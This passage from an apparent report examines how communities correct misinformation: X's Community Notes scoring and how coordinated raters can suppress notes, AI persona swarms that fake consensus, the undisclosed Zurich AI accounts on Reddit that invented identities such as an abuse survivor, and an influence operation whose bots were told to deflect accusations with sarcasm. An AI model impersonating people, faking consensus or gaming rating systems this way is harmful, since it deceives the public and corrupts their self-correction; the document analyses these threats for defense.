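People may also stop paying attention to a warning they have seen many times. In the earlier example of a chatbot that adds 10 points every month, the total effect levels off at 16.7 points. A warning that halves the effect of every conversation would lower that to 8.3. If the warning works only the first time, the total after the fourth conversation is just 0.3 points lower than with no warning.

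A browser or phone company could reach nearly everyone by turning a monitor on by default, but its users would then all be exposed to the same mistakes. Wachowiak and colleagues raise the possibility that a monitor could be biased against some groups or value systems. If millions of people used such a monitor during an election, it could discourage them all from accepting the same honest arguments.

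## Community Notes: crowd fact-checking on social media

A monitoring assistant protects only the person who uses it. Community Notes, the crowd fact-checking system on the social network X, adds corrections to posts for everyone to see. It began as a pilot in January 2021, when X was called Twitter. X publishes the system's code and data, so outsiders can study how a large crowd corrects false claims outside the laboratory. In this section, a false post counts as corrected once all users can see an accurate note on it. A note that appears after most people have seen the post still counts, but it can't undo much of the damage.

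### How X decides which notes to show

Volunteers called contributors write short notes, with sources, on posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to the public if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful. This is an example of bridging, which means ranking content by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree.

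X uses an algorithm to estimate each contributor's viewpoint from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. The algorithm places people who rated the same notes similarly near each other on a line. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the two ends of this line correspond closely to the political left and right.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe the scoring model. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts the rating that contributor *u* gives note *n* as

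μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The last term raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note lean the same way and lowers it if they lean opposite ways. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings at once. As a basic rule, X shows a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

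Suppose 80 left-leaning contributors (viewpoint −1) and 20 right-leaning contributors (viewpoint 1) each rate two notes. Their leniency is zero, and the overall mean is 0.17, the value Truong and colleagues got from X's data. Every left-leaning contributor finds note A helpful, and no right-leaning contributor does. Eighty percent of each group finds note B helpful.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
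| Average rating from the left | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average rating from the right | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Share of all ratings that are "helpful" | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

The two notes would get the same result in an ordinary vote. The model attributes the gap between the camps' ratings of note A to the note's viewpoint. That leaves the midpoint between the camps, 0.5, and subtracting the overall mean gives a helpfulness of 0.33.

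This example leaves out a penalty that pulls every estimate in the real calculation toward zero. The penalty is five times as heavy on helpfulness as on viewpoint, so the model attributes approval to shared politics where possible. Notes with few ratings also get lower scores. In practice, a note needs about 10 ratings before X will show it, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system.

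Bridging protects against errors common within one camp, but not against errors common to both. It also gives either camp something close to a veto over an accurate note.

### Effects on misleading posts

Notes make people less likely to pass on a false post. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compared posts that received notes with estimates of how the same posts would have spread without them. After X attached a note, reposts were 46.1 percent lower, likes 44.1 percent lower, replies 21.9 percent lower and views 13.5 percent lower.

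Notes also lead some people to delete their posts. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chuai and others in which a note reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average and raised the odds of deletion by 103 percent. If someone had a 10 percent chance of deleting a post without a note, a note would raise that chance to about 18 percent.

Other evidence is less favorable. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions a study in which users gained followers and likes after one of their posts received a note. It also mentions a later analysis by Chuai's team, which found that notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation.

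Delay could explain much of the disagreement. Truong and colleagues cite an average wait of 26 hours for notes that X published up to January 2025, by which time most posts are past their peak. Suppose a false post would get 10,000 reposts, 8,000 of them before the note appears. Cutting the remaining 2,000 by 46.1 percent prevents 922 reposts, or about 9 percent of the total. If the note had appeared after the first 2,000 reposts, it would have prevented about 3,700. A note can therefore greatly reduce later reposts but have little effect on the post's total spread.

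### Why most notes never appear

Up to January 2025, X had shown the public only 8.3 percent of proposed notes. Some of the rest were bad notes or duplicates, but Truong and colleagues cite a study of misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note. X never showed an accurate note on 74 percent of those posts.

When notes stall, it is usually because they have too few ratings. In October 2026, DiResta reported in *Briefing* that 88 percent of notes were stuck at "Needs More Ratings," a share that had hardly changed in three years. Miller and colleagues found that 54 percent of the undecided notes had fewer than 10 ratings.

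Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings so that they would know which notes were helpful. When all 2,000 simulated raters rated every note, the algorithm withheld only 1.3 percent of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it withheld more than 40 percent under most assumptions, even though every rater was honest. The two simulations differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests helpful notes often fail to appear because too few people see them.

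When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80 percent of those the algorithm published fell short of the simulation's standard for helpfulness. Such notes could still be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that judged 97 percent of real notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate.

The need for agreement can also keep notes on partisan subjects from appearing. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumors, describes one case in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, a right-wing influencer posted screenshots of changing vote counts as evidence of rigging, and Elon Musk, X's owner, helped spread the claim. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed it. People and AI programs wrote notes, but none got enough agreement to appear.

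Results were also poor before that year's midterm elections. NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, looked for notes on posts that made false claims about the elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that X failed to flag 93.1 percent of these posts. Only 13 had notes. NewsGuard chose the claims, so the figure is weak evidence about notes on other subjects, but late or missing corrections matter a great deal in elections.

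A sustained campaign makes the shortage of ratings worse, because each new false post needs its own note. If contributors supply 100,000 ratings a day and each note needs at least 10, they can approve at most 10,000 notes a day. If a campaign uses AI to produce more false posts than contributors can handle, some will go without notes even if the bridging algorithm works as intended.

### Coordinated raters

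Small groups have already tried to hide notes. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked together to protect 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others connected with the Conservative Party, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. They gave low ratings to 97 percent of the corrective notes and wrote notes saying no correction was needed. An unusually large share of the visible notes on these posts later disappeared. It's hard to know how many of these notes would have disappeared anyway, and not every disappearance was a loss, because the accounts were sometimes right that a note was wrong.

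Public appeals can also draw hostile ratings to a note. Columbia Journalism Review describes how an account called Shadow of Ezra posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note appeared on the post about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note was gone. Researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by this Telegram channel and one other.

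Truong and colleagues simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes to see how many bad raters it would take to suppress helpful notes. When about 12 percent of raters consistently marked down any note that deserved to appear, no helpful notes appeared. X normally discards the ratings of people who disagree with the final outcome more than a third of the time. Beyond 12 percent, the bad raters influenced so many outcomes that this filter no longer caught them.

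A more selective attack was harder to carry out but potentially more useful to a campaign. When 20 percent of raters marked down only the helpful notes leaning one way, all of those notes stayed hidden, while notes leaning the other way were unaffected. If honest raters were polarized or chose notes according to viewpoint, as few as 5 percent of raters could hide 90 percent of the targeted notes.

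Five percent of everyone who had rated a note by June 2025 would be about 58,000 accounts, but a campaign to hide only a few notes would need far fewer. Human-written notes in Li and Bakker's data had a median of 51 ratings, and adding 13 hostile accounts to those 51 would make them a fifth of the raters. The simulations didn't test an attack concentrated on a few notes, though the UK case suggests that one can work.

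AI could also help attackers imitate both camps. The algorithm infers viewpoints only from ratings, so an operator could have some accounts rate like people on the left and others like people on the right, and later have them all rate down the same note. Truong and colleagues picked their bad raters at random, so the simulated attackers already came from both camps.

Getting X to publish a misleading note would be harder than hiding an accurate one, because the misleading note would need apparent support from both sides. An operator with convincing accounts on both sides might supply it. Those accounts would first need believable rating histories, which are tedious for people to build but easy for an AI. Indicator and Columbia Journalism Review described only attempts to hide notes.

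### AI-written notes

AI openly writes a large share of Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. X opened the system to AI writers on this basis in September 2025. An early analysis in Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3 percent of them, according to Indicator.

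X itself turned out to run most of the successful accounts. DiResta reports that in September 2026, six accounts run by X wrote 55 percent of the notes that users saw.

X's program mostly works on posts where users have asked for a note or questioned a claim. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, research the post and write drafts, and other models discard drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. The program then tracks ratings on the notes it submits and deletes those that are rated poorly. In June 2026, it produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000 of them. X showed about 3,600 of the submitted notes.

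Selecting notes this way saves contributors' time. Miller and colleagues report that the program wrote 52 percent of the notes X showed that month but used only 22 percent of all ratings. When the program and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the program's came first 60 percent of the time, excluding notes it later deleted.

Li and Bakker ran an independent test with their own AI writer between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters thought the AI used more neutral language and better sources.

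Even so, X showed only 13 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. The AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and got fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, 0.21 to 0.18. The AI's advantage was largest on subjects such as health and conspiracy theories. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is a problem if AI makes convincing fakes more common.

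These results measure what raters like, which depends only partly on accuracy. X trained one of its two Grok writers on data about what people had found helpful, so it may learn to sound reliable as well as be reliable. In the experiments with expert debaters, inaccurate AI claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Notes must cite sources that raters can check, which should help, but a volunteer with dozens of notes to rate may not open every link.

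### Fewer human writers

Community Notes was already having trouble keeping human writers before AI arrived. Truong and colleagues report that 63 percent of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44 percent of those who started in late 2024. Indicator found that the number of people writing at least one note a month had fallen by 8.4 percent. However, the number of contributors writing in Japanese rose by 8 percent in 2025. People whose notes never appear are less likely to continue writing, so the shortage of ratings may also be driving writers away.

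Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. They point out that the number of notes shown to the public each day rose by 86 percent in the year after AI writers joined, and that no human had proposed a note for 42 percent of the posts that displayed one. But by a rough estimate, the number of human-written notes shown each day has fallen by at least 16 percent. For every 100 notes that X showed daily before the change, it now shows 186, and if X's own accounts write 55 percent of those, everyone else writes about 84. Some people may not bother to write a note when they see that an AI already has.

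X has also been trying to combine human and AI writers. In Collaborative Notes, an AI drafts a note when a contributor asks for one, and contributors then rate it and suggest changes, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. This could keep people involved with less effort, though it has them editing the company's draft instead of writing their own.

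Community Notes was created partly to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, and concentrating the writing in six accounts weakens that purpose. Human raters can still reject anything X's program writes, but they can't approve a note that nobody has proposed. If the program regularly misses some kinds of falsehood, a shrinking group of human writers has to find them. Because closely related models write most of the notes, the same mistake is also likely to appear in many of them.

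### Replacing professional fact-checkers

Other platforms, including TikTok and YouTube, have copied the idea with similar systems. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States in 2025 and introduced its own notes. In September 2026, it began testing them in 16 Latin American countries. Meta's *Community Notes* says the company will consider publishing notes there and moving away from fact-checkers once it is confident that the system works well.

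The best argument for notes is that they may reach people who distrust official sources. DiResta, despite her criticisms, thinks such people can see a legitimacy in a crowd's correction that they don't see in a professional one. Notes can also cover many more posts than a small professional staff, at much lower cost, and the published rules let outsiders check how X selects notes. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the old program had led to "too much censorship," though fact-checkers strongly reject this.

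So far, Meta's notes have left large gaps. Meta published only about 6 percent of proposed notes, according to a company figure cited by Truong and colleagues. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on just 3 percent of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. This comparison favors the professionals because it starts with posts they chose and leaves out any that only the crowd caught, but it does show that the crowd was not doing the same job. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) found a similar difference in the midterms, when notes appeared on politicians' posts but did not always check a factual claim.

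Crowds also depend on professionals for evidence. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that notes about already documented falsehoods are twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. AI writers may depend on professionals even more. DiResta's own bot often can't open state and local government websites, because they block automated visitors, so it can't use the information there until a journalist or fact-checker publishes it. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers and fewer remain, people and AI programs will both have less to cite.

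This dependence matters most in countries with little independent journalism. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, says notes have worked best where civil society is strong and, ideally, contributors can use independent media and take part without fear. In September 2026, it urged Meta to keep professional fact-checking alongside notes and warned that notes alone might lead to real-world harm, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Running both would cost more, but fact-checkers could handle claims the two camps will never agree on, and contributors could cover the many posts professionals never reach.

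## AI personas and false consensus in online communities

An operator who can imitate raters from both political camps could also imitate the discussion itself. A false consensus is the appearance of wide agreement that one operator creates by running many accounts. A community has corrected it when the members, rather than the platform, have ignored, answered or exposed those accounts, and members' opinions have therefore returned to what they would have been without them.

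In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe how AI could make a false consensus much more convincing. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue shared goals but vary what they write, adapt to people's replies, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were fairly easy to spot because they repeated similar messages on a fixed schedule.

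The operator of the AI personas would start the same story in several unrelated communities, matching each community's style, and have the personas like each other's posts. Members would see what looked like independent agreement, perhaps even across party lines, and some would change their minds and repeat the story. Because the personas can run continuously, the operator could keep them in a community for years and slowly change what its members consider normal.

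Much of this is prediction, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harms they describe depend on conditions such as how platforms rank posts. They document parts of the threat, but not a full swarm that changed a community's opinions. Language models have changed people's beliefs in laboratory experiments, deepfakes appeared in several countries' 2024 election campaigns, and a pro-Kremlin network has copied articles across hundreds of websites, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data.

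Schroeder and colleagues' main historical example is the 2016 campaign in which Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove the limits that human staff put on the cost and speed of such campaigns. It is less clear that AI would help with their narrow reach.

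### A sustained push in numbers

In van de Rijt's example, 15 percent of people would choose an option unaided, and others' choices have half the weight in each decision. A planted majority for that option slowly faded. False accounts that keep posting can prevent that decline.

Suppose a fraction *f* of all visible choices always comes from false accounts that back the option, and let *s* be the option's visible share. A real person chooses it with probability 0.075 + 0.5*s*. Counting both kinds of account gives

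*s* = *f* + (1 − *f*)(0.075 + 0.5*s*)

so the visible share settles at

*s* = [*f* + 0.075(1 − *f*)] / [1 − 0.5(1 − *f*)]

The table also shows what happens if people give others' choices a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real community.

| False share of visible choices | Visible support, weight 0.5 | Real people's support, weight 0.5 | Visible support, weight 0.8 | Real people's support, weight 0.8 |
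|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 30% | 23% | 45% | 39% |
| 20% | 43% | 29% | 62% | 53% |
| 30% | 54% | 35% | 73% | 61% |

If people give the choices they see a weight of 0.5, the operator must control about 26 percent of those choices to make the option look like the majority view, though only a third of real people would then choose it. Getting a majority of real people to choose it takes about 70 percent at that weight, but about 17.5 percent at a weight of 0.8. A campaign would therefore work best on questions where people doubt their own judgment, such as the hard quiz questions on which wrong majorities did not correct themselves.

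A single push eventually fades at either weight, but much more slowly at 0.8. Each halving of the false lead there takes 32 times as many choices as the one before, compared with 4 times at the other weight.

The formula assumes that people respond gradually to changes in the visible share. If they respond mainly to which option is ahead, as Gelastopoulos and colleagues often found, raising the visible share from 49 to 51 percent could win over many more real people than the table shows.

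Small communities are much easier targets because the influence of false accounts depends on their share of what people see. Eight false comments are enough to create a visible majority in a discussion of 30 comments, but it would take about 2,600 in a discussion of 10,000.

Opponents can't undo the damage by running an equal number of false accounts. Suppose 30 false accounts promote an option that started with 15 percent support among 70 real people, who give others' choices a weight of 0.5. Adding 30 false accounts on the other side would lower the option's visible share from 54 to 37 percent and its real support from 35 to 26 percent, still well above 15. Equal numbers of false accounts pull the visible split toward 50–50, which overstates support for the less popular side. Returning real support to 15 percent would take nearly six opposing accounts for each of the campaign's.

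### Models of stubborn people

Physicists have studied a similar problem with the voter model, in which people keep adopting the opinions of those around them. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) adds zealots, who never change their minds, and finds that just a few can prevent consensus or even a robust majority. People in the basic model have no preferences of their own, so the weight on others' choices is 1, and the formula above gives the false option 100 percent for any *f* above zero. Even a little independent judgment therefore makes a large difference.

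The noisy voter model, where people sometimes change their opinion without copying anyone, is a closer match. In *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (2017), unequal numbers of zealots shift the whole distribution of opinions toward the side with more zealots. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a critical level of zealotry above which most people who can still change their minds support the side with more zealots. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular formula, though it doesn't prove that real people behave this way.

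False accounts can also discourage opponents from speaking. Suppose 15 of 100 people support an option openly and 85 oppose it openly. Ten false supporters raise visible support to 23 percent. If 40 of the opponents then decide they are outnumbered and stop posting, visible support rises to 36 percent, although nobody has changed their mind.

Krishna, Shirado and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information*, modeled this kind of silence in a network where true and misleading messages compete. They compared the model with experiments in which people shared signals about whether a disaster was coming. Misleading messages dominated when the earliest spreaders held them. In further simulations, starting with people less inclined to censor themselves limited the manipulation and could let accurate information win. A few outspoken members may therefore protect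 a community, as one dissenter did in Asch's experiments.

### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to challenge it. If a comment changes their view, even partly, they award it a "delta." According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments.

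*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a results summary that the researchers later withdrew from public view, explains how the system worked. The system skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three kinds of reply. The first used only the text of the post. The second also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner before it was posted, usually about 15 minutes after the original post.

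| Comments | Share that earned a delta | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with personal information | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, with the post only | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Personal information added only about one point, which could easily be chance and fits the small gains from tailoring in other studies. Training the AI to sound like the forum seems to have made it less persuasive.

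The comparison with humans is weaker. The team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped every post that someone later deleted, which left 478. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rate would look too high. But this probably can't explain the whole gap. If the three groups were about the same size, the AI earned roughly 70 deltas on the remaining posts. Even if it earned none on the deleted ones, its rate across all 1,061 posts would be about 6.6 percent.

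The human comments used for comparison also include quick, low-effort remarks. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual users who commented often, and its personalized replies did better than 99 percent of them. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticizes the lack of controls for other bots, trolls and the way the forum awards deltas. A delta records that someone acknowledged a good point, but nobody measured whether they still held the new view a month later.

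The experiment didn't test a false consensus, because the AI accounts almost never commented in the same discussion. An archive of 1,532 of their comments covers 1,515 discussions, so nearly every poster saw only one AI comment among many human ones. The results show that an undisclosed AI can persuade people in a real community, but not how much more it would persuade them if ten of its accounts agreed with one another.

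*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments, and that the accounts earned more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. This is poor evidence for self-correction, since people can hardly discount a persuader they haven't noticed. However, by the time the forum's moderators published a list of the accounts, Reddit had already removed 21 of the researchers' 34 for breaking its rules, apparently without realizing that they belonged to an experiment.

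### Objections to the experiment

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They told members about it in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), objecting that nobody had consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI, and that the accounts had invented sensitive identities. One AI account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and others posed as a trauma counselor and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also said that the ethics commission had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting it again.

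The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that telling people about the AI would have made the experiment impossible, that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university called the risks minimal and said it had no power to block publication, but it gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed the ethics committee's recommendations.

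Bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers have to tell participants about risks, even low ones. Reddit's chief lawyer called the secret AI experiment on the site "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* also quotes the university as saying that the results would not be published.

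In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asks whether the Reddit forum can still serve its purpose if members suspect they are arguing with bots. Suspicion protects people from false accounts, but it also gives them a reason to dismiss an honest stranger who corrects them. Schroeder and colleagues think some operators may even want people to expose their accounts, because the discovery spreads distrust. Anyone with an unwelcome opinion can then be accused of being a bot.

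### Borrowed identities

With Reddit's permission, the moderators released an archive of the AI comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the tactics in all 1,532 comments.

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the poster | 93.3% |
| Conceding or partly agreeing | 72.6% |
| Citing outside sources, such as research or laws | 74.8% |
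| Appealing to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referring to the poster's identity | 46.1% |
| Claiming an identity | 42.9% |

The typical AI comment conceded something and then attacked the main point. Jaidka and Ahmed say that people on the forum claim authority much less often than the AI comments did, and that when they do, they rely more on experience than on outside sources. But their figures for people come from earlier studies of other discussions, so differences in subject or labeling could explain part of the contrast. The archive also doesn't record which of the three methods produced each comment, and nobody compared comments that used invented identities with similar ones that didn't, so it's unclear whether the false identities made the arguments more persuasive.

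Invented experience is particularly hard for a community to correct because other members can't check it. They can look up a law that a comment cites, but not whether a stranger works at a domestic violence shelter, and a polite person may not want to ask.

AI can also play every participant in a discussion. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) replaced every human comment in real Reddit threads with one from GPT-4o or Llama 3, using a fresh copy of the model for each. The paper reports that language models can generate realistic discussions among many users.

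### Operations that AI companies have caught

AI companies' threat reports give some idea of what operators achieve outside experiments. The table shows five operations from three 2026 OpenAI reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.

| Operation | Content | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Fish Food," linked to Russia | Pro-Russian comments on X and Telegram | 57 to over 150,000 views for six posts from one prompt |
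| "Trolling Stone," with Russian-speaking operators | Praise for a Russian guru in custody in Argentina | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post |
| "No Bell," likely from Russia | Articles and posts about African politics | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page; articles on African news sites |
| "Tech and Tariffs," likely from China | Comments and cartoons attacking US policy | Little or no engagement with most posts |
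| International Burke Institute, promoted from Russia | Posts advertising a self-described expert community | Few views for typical posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each Telegram channel |

"Fish Food" is close to a natural experiment on what AI adds. One prompt produced seven posts, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most-viewed post came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed came from one with 827. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. An operator can now produce a thousand posts for almost nothing but still has to find people to read them, just as a campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot.

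One way around this is to comment where readers already are. "Trolling Stone" accounts replied to *Rolling Stone* Argentina's music posts with complaints about its coverage of the guru. Someone answered "eh????", a small example of how a community pushes back on a clumsy operation. Operators also got articles onto real news sites, where readers had less reason to be suspicious. One supposed expert, "Dr Manuel Godsin," had 53 articles online, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed.

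The reports probably understate what a skilled operator could do. They cover only operations that a company noticed, and companies are least likely to notice the best-hidden ones. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of influence, because people can read ten comments that agree with each other and be swayed without liking any of them. But companies choose their most notable cases to publish, and most of those still reached few people through social media.

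An operation that Anthropic found came closer to Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a swarm. It sold influence to clients and used the language model Claude to decide when each bot account should comment on, like or share a real user's post. According to Candid.Technology, it kept a record of each persona's traits and past interactions, and instructed accounts to respond with humor or sarcasm when accused of being bots. Planning these responses in advance makes it harder for community members to expose the accounts.

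Influence campaigns still use human labor. OpenAI describes a Chinese program with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms. The staff posted and also filed abusive reports against dissidents' accounts. If a platform acts on such reports, it removes the people who might have contradicted the campaign, and the fake accounts make up a larger share of the discussion.

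### An AI participant that made people more accurate

An AI account can also bring a community closer to the truth. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated how much they believed a factual statement about immigration, inflation, oil or overpopulation. Some then saw three other people's answers. The rest saw two other people's answers and a message from an AI that had the correct answer and used news articles to argue for it in a style chosen for the reader.

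On a five-point scale, beliefs moved 0.35 points toward the truth with the AI and 0.10 without it. One table in the paper reverses these two figures, but the text and graphs agree on the order. Participants then chose whom to follow in the next round. About 70 percent of those who could follow the AI did so at least once. The people they followed were also more accurate, with an average error of 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.02 for those followed in the group without the AI. Some of that difference may have arisen because the other people had also seen an AI message, so more of them were accurate.

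The experiment is better evidence of how readily communities accept a confident, well-sourced participant than of how they find the truth. Proma and colleagues gave the AI the right answer, and they acknowledge that a malicious version might spread errors in the same way. Everyone had also agreed to take part knowing that an AI might be present.

An AI can be useful even when it discloses what it is. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, report that their bot broadened the range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI. But honest accounts can face obstacles that deceptive ones avoid. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a fact-checking YouTube account that identified itself as an AI. YouTube removed many of its first comments, probably as spam, either because they contained links to evidence or because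 the account disclosed in them that it was a bot. One user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. The Zurich accounts, which hid what they were, built up a good reputation.

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning AI swarms could cancel out malicious ones, partly because honest operators can't impersonate people and outrage often spreads further than a careful answer. They would allow clearly labeled AI accounts to reply to confirmed manipulation, but only under independent oversight, because a government could use the same accounts against its critics.

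### Detecting coordinated accounts

Platforms can look for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, for example by posting the same links within minutes of each other. They can do this without deciding who is right about a political question. The approach also works on crude operations. The accounts that OpenAI linked to "Tech and Tariffs" were new and had few followers, and X seems to have suspended them without OpenAI's help.

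AI makes the similarities between false accounts harder to find, since each account can have its own writing style, schedule and interests. Real movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts. Suppose 1 percent of a million accounts are false, and a detector catches 90 percent of those and flags 1 percent of real users. It would flag 9,000 false accounts and 9,900 real people. If the platform silences everyone flagged, it may remove some of the members who would have corrected the false consensus.

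Even so, detection can be useful without being close to perfect. In the earlier example with 70 people and 30 false accounts, removing half of the false accounts lowers the option's visible share from 54 to about 40 percent, and removing nine in ten lowers it to 22 percent. The operator will try to replace them, so a platform has to keep finding false accounts faster than the operator can build believable new ones. Schroeder and colleagues accept that attackers will adapt, and aim to make attacks more expensive and more likely to be discovered.

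Platforms may be reluctant to search for AI personas, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose compulsory monitoring with public audits, and penalties such as removal from app stores. They also propose an optional "AI shield" for users that labels or hides posts from suspected swarms. A shield could help a community correct itself, but a swarm might file false reports to get its opponents labeled.

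### Proof of personhood

Another approach is to check that each account belongs to a real person. A site could ask for proof without learning the person's name, then let them post anonymously. If each person could have only one verified account, an operator with 300 staff would have about 300 accounts instead of several thousand.

But this "proof-of-human" would exclude some of the people it is meant to protect. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that dissidents and whistleblowers often need to stay anonymous. They also suggest repeating the check from time to time, because criminals can hijack verified accounts.

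They also suggest small subscription fees. At $1 a month, 1,000 accounts would cost $12,000 a year, which might stop a prankster but would be a small expense for the operators of "Fish Food," who proposed an annual budget of up to $600,000.

Proof of personhood limits how many accounts each person can have, but it doesn't show who wrote the posts. A verified person can paste in AI-written text or rent their account to a campaign. Knowing that 20 agreeing comments came from 20 different people would help a reader decide how much weight to give them, but those people could still all be working from the same script.

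## The 2026 US midterms: a fake video and the chatbots that repeated it

Many people who distrust what they see on social media now ask a chatbot whether it's true. A fake video released two weeks before the 2026 US midterm elections shows how that can go wrong. In this section, the public has corrected a false claim if people who heard it stop believing it because they or others have checked it. A platform's removal of the video doesn't count as correction.

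### How the video spread

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted two videos of a man who said that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, had sexually assaulted him in 2012, when Talarico was his teacher. Talarico had taught at the school the man named, and the account used the name of a real former student. But the real student said in a phone interview the next day that he was not the man in the videos and that Talarico had never abused him, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026). A detection tool rated both videos more than 99 percent likely to be AI-generated.

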